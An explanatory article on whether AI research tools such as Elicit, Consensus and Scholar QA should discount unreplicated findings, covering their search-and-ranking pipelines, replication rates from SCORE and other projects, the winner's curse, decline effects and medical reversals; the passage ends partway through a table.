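# Should AI research tools discount new findings that have not been replicated?

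## What does it mean to discount an unreplicated finding?

To discount an unreplicated finding is to give it less weight than it would carry at face value. AI research tools such as Elicit, Consensus and OpenScholar use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to find scientific papers and write a cited answer or review. They do some of the work of a systematic review, in which a team of researchers collects and evaluates all the relevant studies under strict rules. A medical systematic review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, while an AI tool takes minutes. Because the tools are so fast, they encounter results that no review team has evaluated yet, many of them from a single study that nobody has repeated.

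Suppose a user asks whether a plant extract relieves chronic back pain. The tool finds a trial from last month in which 30 patients took a concentrated form of the extract and 30 took a placebo. Those on the extract ended up 15 points lower on a 100-point pain scale. The tool also finds a ten-year-old review of eight trials of the ordinary extract, which concluded that it did little or nothing. The case is invented, but the problem is common, and much of the outcome depends on steps that come before the tool writes anything.

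### From question to answer in four steps

In *Ai2 Scholar QA*, Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) made their tool's entire pipeline public, which can be divided into search, ranking, reading and writing.

In the search step, discounting a finding means excluding it. A language model rewrites the user's question as queries for two search services and picks out any limits the user has set on year, venue or field. The services then return up to 256 passages from full papers and 20 abstracts. A year filter can exclude a paper, and so can a filter against preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). The librarian Tay (2025) notes in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that Consensus offers a preprint filter. Papers can also be excluded unintentionally. Keenious, a literature search service, warns that its index may lack publications from the last few days. Asai, He and colleagues (2024),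 in *OpenScholar*, describe a tool that runs three searches in parallel, one of which takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. A month-old trial has almost no citations, so that search would nearly always pick the old review over it.

Next, a second model scores each passage for relevance to the question, and Scholar QA keeps the best 50. In one run of Consensus's deep search that Tay examined, 1,047 hits were narrowed to 573 eligible papers and then to 50. By default, the report at the end of Elicit's systematic-review workflow includes only the 80 papers with the highest screening scores. Scholar QA's ranking model uses only relevance, but other tools add further signals. OpenScholar mixes citation counts into the relevance score. Pathfinder, an astronomy tool in the survey *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), weights papers by time and citations,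 and Keenious gives recent papers a small boost that fades with age. Signals like these would raise last month's trial for being recent and lower it for having few citations, but none of them reflects whether anyone has replicated it.

In the reading step, a model goes through the remaining papers. Scholar QA's model copies quotes relevant to the question and drops any paper it judges irrelevant. It handles each paper separately, so it does not compare the trial with the review at this step. A discount here would be a label on each paper. The AI agent in *Medea*, which supports drug discovery, scores each paper for relevance and type of study before it writes. A tool could also record how many patients took part and whether a separate team had tested the claim. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly says that an automated scientist needs information on who made a claim, on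 what evidence, and whether others later corrected, challenged or replicated it.

The tool then writes the answer. Scholar QA's model draws up an outline, files the quotes under its headings and writes one section at a time, with instructions to cite a source for each claim. OpenScholar's model drafts an answer, produces up to three comments on the draft, searches again where a comment points to a gap, and checks the citations. Newer systems repeat the search and drafting steps more often. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents DR Tulu, a successor with multi-step search. At this stage, the tool can discount a finding through wording and order. It may put the trial first or last, with or without a clause such as "one small trial, which nobody has yet repeated". Readers can see that clause and disagree with it, but a paper that a ranking formula left in fifty-first place is absent from the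 answer, which is the kind of omission that worries Tay.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, divides formal evidence synthesis into six stages, including one for assessing the quality of the evidence between data extraction and analysis. Scholar QA has no separate step for this, so any such judgement has to happen during the reading and writing.

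### The vocabulary

The table defines seven terms that recur in arguments over how far to trust a study. Its definitions of replication and reproduction follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). Its figures for significance and power assume that pain scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points.

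| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A test of the same claim on new data, or on existing data the original study did not use | A second team gives the concentrated extract to 300 other patients |
| Reproduction | A rerun of the original analysis on the original data | A statistician runs the trial's own code on its own data and gets 15 points again |
| Effect size | How large a measured difference or relation is | 15 points on the pain scale |
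| Statistical significance | A result passes if data at least as extreme would be rare (by convention, under 5% of the time) were there no effect | If the extract did nothing, about 2% of such trials would show a gap this large |
| Power | The probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real | The trial had about a 63% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, and 12% for a true gap of 5 |
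| Base rate | The share of claims of a given kind that are true, or that replicate, before one knows anything about the particular claim | If 10 in 100 supplements for back pain work, the base rate is 10% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the claims to which a tool gives 70%, about 70 in 100 hold up |

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, acknowledges that some of its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. FORRT's *Replicability*, a glossary entry, describes the word as an umbrella term that fields use differently. A tool that takes the word "reproduced" in a paper at face value may therefore mislabel the finding.

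The mistake would matter because the two checks detect different problems. A reproduction can expose a coding error or a misprinted number, but it cannot show whether those 60 patients happened to be unusual. SCORE, a large US research programme, ran both checks on social and behavioural papers from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) assessed reproducibility in a sample of 600 papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims on independent data and replicated about half. The Center for Open Science, which took part, says that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication.

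Whether a later study counts as a replication can be a matter of judgement. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Whether a team repeating it today should use Obama or the current president depends on which features of the original study matter to the claim. The back-pain trial raises the same difficulty. If the concentrated extract is only more of the same substance, the eight trials in the review have already tested much the same claim, and the new result differs from theirs. If concentration changes what the extract does in the body, only the team that first made the claim has tested it. A tool has to judge which is the case before it can call the trial unreplicated.

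### Recent, unreplicated, contrary

People call a finding new because it is recent, because nobody has tested it again, or because it contradicts what most people in the field believe. Last month's trial is new in all three senses, at least if the concentrated extract counts as a separate treatment. This makes it easy to discount the trial for being recent, when the real problem is that nobody has replicated it.

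An unreplicated finding is often neither recent nor surprising. For example, a 1998 study of 40 nurses might have linked night shifts to back pain, as doctors would expect, and be cited in textbooks even though no one has repeated it. A rule based only on publication date would not discount this finding, though it is no better replicated than one from last month. Its many citations may even be mistaken for confirmation, which is why *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says a synthesis should distinguish independent evidence from repeated citation of one original result.

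A trial from last week that has 3,000 patients, repeats an earlier trial and gets the same answer is recent, but it is neither small nor unreplicated. The successful replications in the SCORE programme are real examples. Tyner and colleagues published them in April 2026, and each one retested a claim that was at least seven years old. A tool that discounted everything from the past year would discount the studies that settle whether older findings deserve belief.

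A finding can also contradict accepted belief when it is old and well tested. Double-blind trials in the 1980s and 1990s repeatedly failed to find that sugar makes children hyperactive, but many parents still think it does. Paediatric researchers accepted the result long ago, so whether it counts as contrary depends on whose belief is used for comparison. A tool that compares a paper with "accepted belief" needs a definition of that term, which could refer to what specialists believe, what the public believes, or what the tool's language model learned in training.

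Mixed cases are also common. In November 2026, Cochrane's *New evidence questions benefits of turmeric for knee arthritis* reported that turmeric supplements may give little or no clinically important pain relief, although earlier research had suggested a benefit. The finding was new, but it rested on nine studies with 1,245 people, so a discount meant for results from a single study would be misplaced.

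Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference in replication success by year of publication. They could have missed a modest trend, since their papers span only ten years and the replications cover 164 of them. Still, the result gives a tool no reason to treat a paper's age as even a rough sign of its reliability.

An unreplicated finding, which nobody has tested again, also differs from one that failed to replicate, where a second study looked for the effect and did not find it. Tyner and colleagues list false negatives, poorly designed replications and overlooked differences between the two studies among the reasons a correct finding can fail to replicate.

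### Probability, size and prominence

The word "discount" is as loose as "new". A tool can lower the probability it gives to a claim. For example, it might put the chance that the concentrated extract works at 40%, where someone who had read only the trial would say 90%. It can lower its estimate of the effect, accepting that the extract probably does something but expecting a benefit of 6 points instead of 15. Or it can keep both estimates and make the trial less prominent by moving it down the page, into a note, or out of the answer.

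A reader may need one of these and be badly served by another. Someone deciding whether to pay for the extract every month cares about the size of the benefit, and may value a near-certain gain of 2 points less than an even chance of 15. An unlikely claim can also deserve prominence. If three patients in the trial had developed liver damage, the warning would belong near the top of the answer even if the chance that the extract caused it was low.

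The ranking signals in current tools mostly affect how prominently a finding appears, and they are poor guides to how likely it is to be true. According to the University of Virginia Library, Consensus tags some papers "Highly Cited" but explains that this does not necessarily make their results more valid. Tay adds that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the recent papers that refute them. In those cases, ranking by citations discounts the refutation by placing it below the claim it refuted.

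The three also differ in how easily they can be checked. Replications can show whether stated probabilities were well calibrated, and a later, larger trial can show whether 6 points was a better forecast than 15. There is no comparable test for a place in a ranking. Giving a finding a low probability is also different from calling it false. The Center for Open Science similarly distinguishes a claim's credibility, meaning whether it is worth taking seriously, from its truth.

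### Two ways to be wrong

A tool that accepts the trial's result without discounting it may spread a false finding. Patients would then buy an extract that does nothing, a few would give up a treatment that was helping them, and other writers would copy the answer. But discounting the trial could withhold a true result, leaving people in pain until one team has run a second trial and another has reviewed it.

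Withholding a finding can do serious harm, but this harm is harder to see because people don't complain about treatments they never heard of. The New Republic reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were frequently out of date by the time they appeared, and clinicians and policymakers often had to act on syntheses that lagged behind the science.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 striking first results are true. A tool that reports them all spreads 60 false ones, while a tool that waits for replication avoids most of those but withholds the 40 true ones in the meantime. Any cutoff in between reduces one error by increasing the other, and only information that helps to tell true results from false ones can reduce both. Stating a probability helps somewhat, because readers can then decide which error matters more to them. If an extract that is cheap and known to be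 harmless has a 40% chance of working, a person in severe pain with no other options might reasonably try it, while a health service that would have to buy it for a million patients might just as reasonably wait.

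## How often do published findings fail to replicate, and how much do first estimates shrink?

About half of published positive findings in the social and behavioural sciences replicate, and the effects measured in replications are typically half their original size or less. An AI research tool could use the first figure as a base rate for whether a finding will hold up, and the second to decide how far to reduce its estimated effect. But both figures vary considerably with the definition of success, the field and the size of the original study.

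### The SCORE replications

The broadest recent evidence comes from the SCORE programme. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues began with a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication and looked for teams with the right skills. Teams started replicating 198 papers and finished 164. Cost and expertise influenced which papers got a replication, and nobody knows whether the cheaper studies were more or less replicable.

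Each team obtained the original materials where it could, had its design peer reviewed and registered its analysis plan before starting. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The rate was lower, at 49.3%, when Tyner and colleagues gave every paper the same weight, so that each claim from a paper with three retested claims counted as a third. In 40.4% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

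The effect was also smaller in the replication for four papers in five. The median correlation, which would be 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation that one variable accounts for in the other, which is the square of the correlation, fell by 82%.

Replication rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 of the papers were in education and the differences could easily be due to chance. A tool therefore has little reason to trust one discipline more than another, or one publication year more than another (p = 0.14). The size of the original effect may be more informative. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when teams collected new data. When they used existing data, the original correlations were smaller and the median fell only from 0.13 to 0.10.

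Findings held up more often when analysts reused the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), other SCORE teams reran the analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the published result for 74% of them. In a separate exercise on 100 papers, independent analysts chose their own methods, and 74% of their reanalyses led to the original conclusion.

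### Thirteen ways to count a success

The 49.3% figure uses one definition of success. Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve others. The strictest of the thirteen passed only 28.6% of papers and the most lenient passed 74.8%, while the middle one gave the same 49.3%.

The table shows six of the thirteen measures. The last column applies them to a hypothetical pair of studies built from SCORE's medians. The original has 206 observations and a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 observations and a correlation of 0.10. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit a study's data.

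| Measure | The replication succeeds if | Papers that pass | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original effect in the replication's interval | The original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | Fails (interval 0.02 to 0.18) |
| Replication effect in the original's interval | The new estimate lies inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% | Fails (interval 0.12 to 0.37) |
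| Statistical significance | The new result is significant and in the same direction | 49.3% | Passes |
| Prediction interval | The new estimate lies in the range one would expect given the imprecision of both studies | 51.2% | Passes narrowly (range 0.09 to 0.39) |
| Small telescopes | The new estimate is not significantly below the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% | Passes |
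| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% | Passes |

The same two results pass four tests and fail two. They are good evidence that an effect exists and that it is smaller than 0.25, and the measures differ in which of these they test. The confidence-interval measures require the two effect sizes to match, so a replication can fail by finding a much larger effect. The significance test requires only some effect in the right direction. Meta-analysis is the easiest to pass because it counts the original study again and SCORE included only originals with positive results.

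A tool that reads "this finding replicated" in a paper therefore needs to check how replication was measured. If the measure was statistical significance, the replication supports the claim that an effect exists, but it doesn't justify citing the original estimate of its size.

### What a failed replication leaves open

A failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, even with the median power of 99.6%, because that figure assumes the original study measured the effect correctly. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 observations has only about a 65% chance of detecting it, so roughly a third of such replications would fail even though the effect is real.

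This makes the replication rate a poor measure of how many claims are true. Suppose that replications detect 65% of real effects (their statistical power) and that 2.5% of false claims pass by luck. A success rate of 49% would then mean that about 75% of the original claims were true. With 95% power, the same success rate would mean that only 51% were true. Real effects vary in size, so neither figure is an estimate for SCORE, but the difference shows how much the result depends on power.

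A successful replication does not prove that a finding is true. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a confounding factor, in which case both will produce the same misleading result. For example, if people who buy a supplement also exercise more, repeated surveys could link the supplement to less back pain even if it does nothing.

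A replication rate near 50% doesn't show that a field is doing badly. Rubin argues in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* that nobody has established what the rate should be. Researchers who tested only safe ideas could replicate almost everything and learn very little. Rubin adds that in earlier projects people expected about 63% of findings to replicate when about 50% did, which is a moderate overestimate. A tool needs the rate only as a starting point for claims it has no other information about, so it doesn't have to settle whether the rate amounts to a crisis.

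### Earlier projects

Other projects have produced broadly similar results. *Are Effect Sizes in Emotional Intelligence Field Declining?* (Gong and Jiao, 2019) summarises the best-known one, which repeated 100 psychology studies. 97% of the original results were significant, compared with 36% of the replications, and the average effect halved. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer and colleagues, 2016) reports that 11 of 18 repeated experiments replicated, with effects averaging about two-thirds of the original size. Effects shrank much more in laboratory cancer research. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington and colleagues, 2021) reports that when 50 experiments from 23 papers were repeated, the median effect was 85% smaller than the original.

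For medical treatments, an early and influential count came from John Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*. Ioannidis took 49 clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each, 45 of which had claimed that a treatment worked. Later studies contradicted seven of these claims, found weaker effects for another seven and supported 20. The other 11 remained largely untested, despite all those citations. Of the 34 claims that had faced a real test, then, 59% held up at something like full strength. (How often trials overturn established practice is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

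In drug development, companies usually follow a mid-sized phase II trial with a larger phase III trial, which serves as a replication. Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, cite research showing that phase III trials confirmed only 40% of the phase II trials in which a significant benefit was reported.

### The winner's curse

First estimates can shrink in later studies even if every researcher is honest and every study is well run. If only significant results are published, the published estimates tend to be too large. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overvalued the prize.

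The invented back-pain trial from the previous section has 30 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate, is about 6.5 points. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is nearly 13 points. If the extract truly lowers pain by 6.5 points, or one standard error, a perfectly accurate estimate would not be significant. The trial's power is the probability that chance adds at least another 0.96 standard errors, which is about 17%.

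The average of the estimates that pass follows from the shape of the bell curve. If the threshold lies *a* standard errors above the true effect, the passing estimates exceed the true effect by an average of

φ(*a*) / [1 − Φ(*a*)]

standard errors, where φ(*a*) is the height of the curve at the threshold and 1 − Φ(*a*) is the share of the curve beyond it. For *a* = 0.96 this is 0.252 / 0.169, or about 1.49. The average significant estimate is therefore 1 + 1.49 = 2.49 standard errors. That is about 16 points, or 2.5 times the truth. (The calculation ignores the 0.2% of trials that would be significant in the wrong direction.)

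Now suppose the trial had 235 patients in each group. The standard error drops to 2.3 points, so the same true benefit is 2.8 standard errors and the power is 80%. The threshold is now below the true benefit, and the filter removes only the lowest fifth of estimates. The rest average 7.3 points, or 1.1 times the true benefit.

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average significant estimate, in standard errors | Exaggeration |
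|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.4 | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.1 times |

The third column hardly changes between the first two rows, although the true effect doubles. When power is low, the size of a significant estimate depends mostly on the significance threshold. The 15-point benefit reported in the back-pain trial is therefore a very poor guide to how well the extract works. If the true benefit were 5 points, trials of this size that reached significance would report 16 on average. If the extract did nothing, the few that came out significantly in its favour would still report about 15.

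How much significant results exaggerate effects depends on the power of the studies, which is often low. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* (Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2023) examined 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so its average can serve as the true effect when judging a single study. After correcting those averages for publication bias, Yang and colleagues estimated that a typical study had 15% power and that significant results exaggerated the effect about fourfold. About 8% of significant results would have pointed in the wrong direction.

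By a rough calculation, the winner's curse could explain about half of the shrinkage in SCORE. If every true correlation were 0.10 and every original study had 206 observations, power would be about 30% and the significant results would average 0.18. The actual median among the original studies was 0.25. Some of the remaining gap could come from researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best one, and some from differences between the original studies and the replications. Real studies vary much more than this calculation allows, so the estimate of half is only a rough guide.

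The winner's curse depends on how results are selected for publication as well as on sample size. If journals commit to publishing trials before anyone knows the results, the estimates are right on average, even when the trials are small and the estimates imprecise. This is a reason for a tool to discount a study less when it can determine that the study would have been published whatever the result.

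### Early trials of medical treatments

If first estimates are too high, reported effects should fall as later studies appear. Researchers call this fall the decline effect. In medicine, *Treatment Effect in Earlier Trials of Patients With Chronic Medical Conditions* (Alahdab, Farah and colleagues, 2018) examined 70 meta-analyses covering 930 randomised trials of drugs and devices. In 37% of the meta-analyses, the largest effect or the greatest heterogeneity (disagreement between results) occurred in the first two trials. These early trials reported effects averaging 2.67 times the pooled effect.

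Dividing every early result by 2.67 would be a mistake. In the abstract, the ratio describes only the early trials that Alahdab and colleagues had already classed as exaggerated, which partly explains why it is so high. Mayo Clinic's press release, *Early results from clinical trials not all they’re cracked up to be*, applies it to first and second trials in general. The release also compares these with later trials, whereas the abstract compares early trials with the pooled effect, which includes them. The figure is a ratio of relative effects, such as risk ratios, so it cannot be applied directly to a difference of 15 points on a pain scale.

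The 37% also needs to be compared with chance. If the trials in a meta-analysis appeared in random order, the probability that the largest effect was in the first two would be 2 divided by the number of trials. The 70 meta-analyses had between 5 and 48 trials each, with an average of 13, so this probability would be 40% for the smallest, 15% for one of average size and 4% for the largest. Across all 70, chance alone would put the largest effect in the first two trials in 15% to 33% of cases, depending on how the sizes were distributed. The heterogeneity criterion would add more cases by chance. The excess over chance could therefore be substantial or close to zero.

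Alahdab and colleagues found no significant link between exaggeration and trial size, funding, blinding or early stopping, and called the phenomenon unpredictable. Some of it may reflect real differences between patients rather than error. CenterWatch's *Mayo Clinical Reports Treatment Benefits May Be Exaggerated in Early Clinical Trial* reports their suggestion that early trials select patients narrowly, while later ones admit a wider range of people. A treatment could work better for the first group than for the second.

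Larger or more representative samples of the literature show less exaggeration in first estimates. *A large-scale assessment of temporal trends in meta-analyses using systematic review reports* (Fanshawe, Shaw and Spence, 2017) covers 1,288 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. In 57% of them, the first study's estimate was in the same direction as the pooled estimate but more extreme, compared with about half expected by chance. The difference between the first study and the later ones was statistically significant in 13%.

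*Average effect estimates remain similar as evidence evolves from single trials* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2016) examined a random sample of 100 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had graded as high quality. First trials overestimated some effects and underestimated others, with no clear pattern, and the average change as evidence accumulated was only 0.16 standard deviations. But when the first trial reported an effect above 0.5 standard deviations, the average change was 0.68, and the large effect often faded. The back-pain trial's gap of 15 points is 0.6 standard deviations, so that trial would belong to this group.

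These results fit the winner's curse better than a general rule that early trials exaggerate. Large effects from small trials shrink, as the winner's curse predicts, but modest first estimates are about as likely to rise as to fall. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found that small trials of Covid-19 treatments gave odds ratios about 15% more favourable than those of large trials. The gap was 19% for small trials that appeared before the first large one.

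An early negative result can also mislead. *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?* covers 647 meta-analyses. When the first trial found no significant effect, the combined evidence was significant in 42% of cases. A tool that discounts only positive findings would give these early negatives full weight, even though many of the trials were too small to detect the benefit.

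### First studies of risk factors and biological markers

Studies that link a gene, a brain measurement or a blood test to a disease are often easier to run than randomised trials, and their first results vary far more in reliability. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues compared the first study with the later meta-analysis for 663 such links, covering 12 conditions including schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and breast cancer. They counted a significant first result as replicated if the meta-analysis was also significant in the same direction and the first study's estimate of the effect was no more than twice the meta-analysis's. By that standard, 44% of the 359 significant first results replicated.

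In 256 cases, both the first study and the meta-analysis found an effect. In 97 of these (38%), the first estimate was more than twice as large as the pooled one.

Replication rates vary widely between fields. Among the links with the most conclusive meta-analyses, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that 38 of 44 significant first studies of behaviour and cognition in psychiatric disorders replicated, but only 1 of 16 on psychiatric genetics did. The behavioural effects were large enough for small studies to detect, whereas the genetic effects were tiny and the studies were far too small to find them reliably. In the genetics of neurological and bodily diseases, samples became more than six times larger in 2005 to 2009, and the replication rate of first studies tripled.

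Publication year did not itself predict replication, and journal prestige did so only weakly, in a few subgroups. First results with p-values below 0.005 were no more likely to replicate than those just under 0.05. A tool would learn more from the sample size and the effects typical of the field than from any of these three signals.

### When does an effect decline over time?

Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, compared the first estimates of 36 psychological effects with the pooled estimates from meta-analyses in the journal *Intelligence*. The pooled estimate was weaker in 20 cases and stronger in 10. In the other six, the two estimates had opposite signs. Declines averaged 0.18 on the correlation scale, and increases averaged 0.08. The first studies had an average statistical power of 66% for effects that later grew, 49%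 for those that declined and 16% for those that reversed.

Pietschnig and colleagues explain why such declines can take years. Suppose the true correlation is 0.19 but the first paper reports 0.30. A careful researcher who wants 80% power will calculate from the published figure that 85 participants are enough, but the true effect requires 214. With only 85, the replication will usually be significant only if it also overestimates the effect. If it isn't significant, it may never be published. The first few published replications can therefore repeat the original exaggeration.

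In ecology, the average decline in effect size was small, at 0.006 standard deviations a year. Yang and colleagues examined 87 meta-analyses and found a statistically significant decline over time in only 13 (15%). Another 54 showed a decline that was not statistically significant, and 20 showed none. In total, 77% showed some decline, more than the half expected by chance.

This decline is small despite the fourfold exaggeration in the same data, probably because later ecological studies were also small and went through the same selection, which kept their results high. After correcting for small-study bias and for declines, Yang and colleagues found that 33 of 50 significant pooled effects were no longer significant. A steady effect across many small studies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a tool should check whether any study was large enough to detect a much smaller effect.

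A single group of researchers may also account for a steep decline in effect size. In 2009 and 2010, prominent papers reported that ocean acidification severely disrupts the behaviour of fish. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 studies in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification* and found that the average effect had fallen to less than a tenth of its early size. A shift towards less sensitive species, older fish or behaviours unrelated to smell did not explain the decline. Of the 15 studies with the largest effects, 13 averaged fewer than 30 fish per treatment.

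At the journal editors' request, Clements and colleagues then removed all 41 studies that included a lead investigator of the early papers as an author. The remaining 50, which date from 2012 onward, showed no visible decline. Other scientists have questioned the validity of some of the early work, and Clements and colleagues left open whether invalid data played a part. In any case, a tool that counted papers in 2012 would have recorded growing support that came largely from one circle of authors. Counting independent teams would have given a better warning.

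### Four kinds of decline

A decline in an effect does not always mean that the first study was wrong. The psychologists John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler distinguish four types of decline, which Gong and Jiao describe with examples.

In a false positive decline, the estimate shrinks because there was never an effect. The claim that listening to Mozart improves thinking began with a statistical fluke, and later studies brought the estimate down towards zero. In an inflated decline, the effect is real but the first estimates were too high. Early estimates of the advantage symmetrical males have in attracting mates were exaggerated, and they fell when later researchers reduced their measurement errors.

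An under-specified decline happens when the original authors leave out a condition that the effect needs. One study found that people who act on intuition cooperate more in an economic game, but its authors did not report that all the participants were new to the game. Later studies with experienced players found a smaller effect. Finally, a genuinely decreasing decline happens when the world changes. White American students' prejudice towards African Americans fell over the decades, so a later study that found less prejudice did not contradict an earlier one.

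Each type calls for a different correction. A tool should assign a lower probability to a claim that is probably a fluke, and report a smaller effect size for an inflated result. It should add the missing condition (such as "in people new to the game") to an under-specified finding, and a date to a finding about a changing society. A single discount for all four would make readers vaguely distrust results that may be sound within their limits.

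A tool that has only the first study usually cannot tell which type it is facing. Researchers discovered the missing condition in the cooperation game because later results differed. Until then, a tool could at most describe the participants and setting precisely, so that readers could judge how widely the result might apply.

### A retracted claim of high replicability

In 2023, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko, Schooler and colleagues, appeared to confirm reformers' hope that better methods would make new findings more reliable. Four laboratories developed 16 new findings using large samples and plans registered in advance, then tried to replicate one another's work. Neuroscience News' *Best Practices Boost Replicability in Social Behavior Studies* reports that 86% of the replication attempts were significant and that the effects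 averaged 97% of their original size. The article's summary mistakenly combines the two figures into a "97% average replication rate".

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica (2024), who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. Among other faults, the notice lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors had also stated that they registered the main analyses in advance when they had not. Advance registration was one of the methods whose value the paper was supposed to demonstrate.

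Jessica raises a more basic problem with the 86% figure. The laboratories ran pilot studies and chose which effects to take forward, and the paper sometimes counted the pilots as the "original discoveries" and sometimes the larger confirmatory studies that followed. An effect that has held up in a pilot and then in a large confirmatory test has already been replicated once, in a sense. A high success rate after that point is therefore weak evidence about newly discovered effects, which are the kind a research tool is likely to encounter.

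The retraction does not show that good methods fail. The winner's curse calculation still implies that estimates from large studies will shrink less, and the genetic studies that Dumas-Mallet and colleagues examined became more reliable as their samples grew. But the 86% figure cannot be used as a base rate for preregistered research. The Neuroscience News article does not mention the retraction, so a tool that relied on it would repeat the claim as if it still stood.

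### Fields that these rates do not cover

SCORE's rates apply to quantitative studies of people that reported an effect and appeared in prominent social and behavioural journals from 2009 to 2018. Tyner and colleagues caution that less prominent journals might have done better or worse. Many journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018. The Center for Open Science says that these and other reforms might have made newer papers more repeatable, but SCORE could not test this.

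For clinical trials, comparisons between first trials and later meta-analyses are a better guide than SCORE, but they include only treatments that were tested again, so they leave out any that researchers dropped as unpromising after one trial. The studies of risk factors have the same gap. In ecology, Yang and colleagues describe direct assessments of replicability as exceedingly rare, so their estimates depend on statistical corrections to the published record.

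None of the projects in this section sampled physics, chemistry, engineering, computer science or mathematics, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to those fields. A chemist may be able to repeat a reaction in an afternoon, and a mathematician can check a proof without collecting data, but a survey of voters in a particular election can never be repeated exactly. A tool that applied a 50% base rate to a new battery material would be using a figure from studies of students, firms and voters.

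## When a new trial contradicts accepted practice, which proves right?

The new trial usually proves right, at least where later research has settled the question. When randomised trials in leading medical journals found an established treatment no better than a lesser one, conclusive systematic reviews agreed with the trial about eleven times in twelve. But nearly half of these trials have no conclusive review, and the reviews that confirmed a trial generally included it in their evidence.

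When a new trial finds that an accepted treatment does not work, researchers call the result a medical reversal. In most of the failed replications described above, a study instead claimed an effect that later studies did not find.

### How researchers identify a reversal

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. For each of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, they recorded whether the practice was new or already in use and whether it did better than the alternative. They judged 139 articles inconclusive and sorted the rest into four groups.

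| | Better than the alternative | No better |
|---|---|---|
| New practice | Replacement (756) | Back to the drawing board (165) |
| Established practice | Reaffirmation (138) | Reversal (146) |

When a better treatment replaces an older one, the older one may still have helped people. A reversal means that the practice was no better for patients than a lesser treatment. Of the 363 articles that tested standard care, 146 (40.2%) reversed it, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

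Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* for 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* for 2011 to 2017. They included only randomised trials. They considered a practice established if guidelines recommended it or if they could document its use outside a trial. They considered a result negative if the trial missed its main goal, or if it measured something like survival and found no advantage. They found 415 tentative reversals. They then looked for a systematic review of each practice and removed the 19 trials that a review had refuted, which left 396.

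### The choice of denominator

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that those 396 reversals make up 13% of the 3,017 randomised trials in the sample. But 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments that doctors were not yet using, so they could not produce a reversal. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals.

Other researchers have made similar counts in single specialties. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covered three cancer journals, and *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covered six journals on the gut and liver. In every count, the percentage of reversals rises steeply when it is calculated from a narrower set of studies.

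| Count | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of studies of any practice | Share of studies of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
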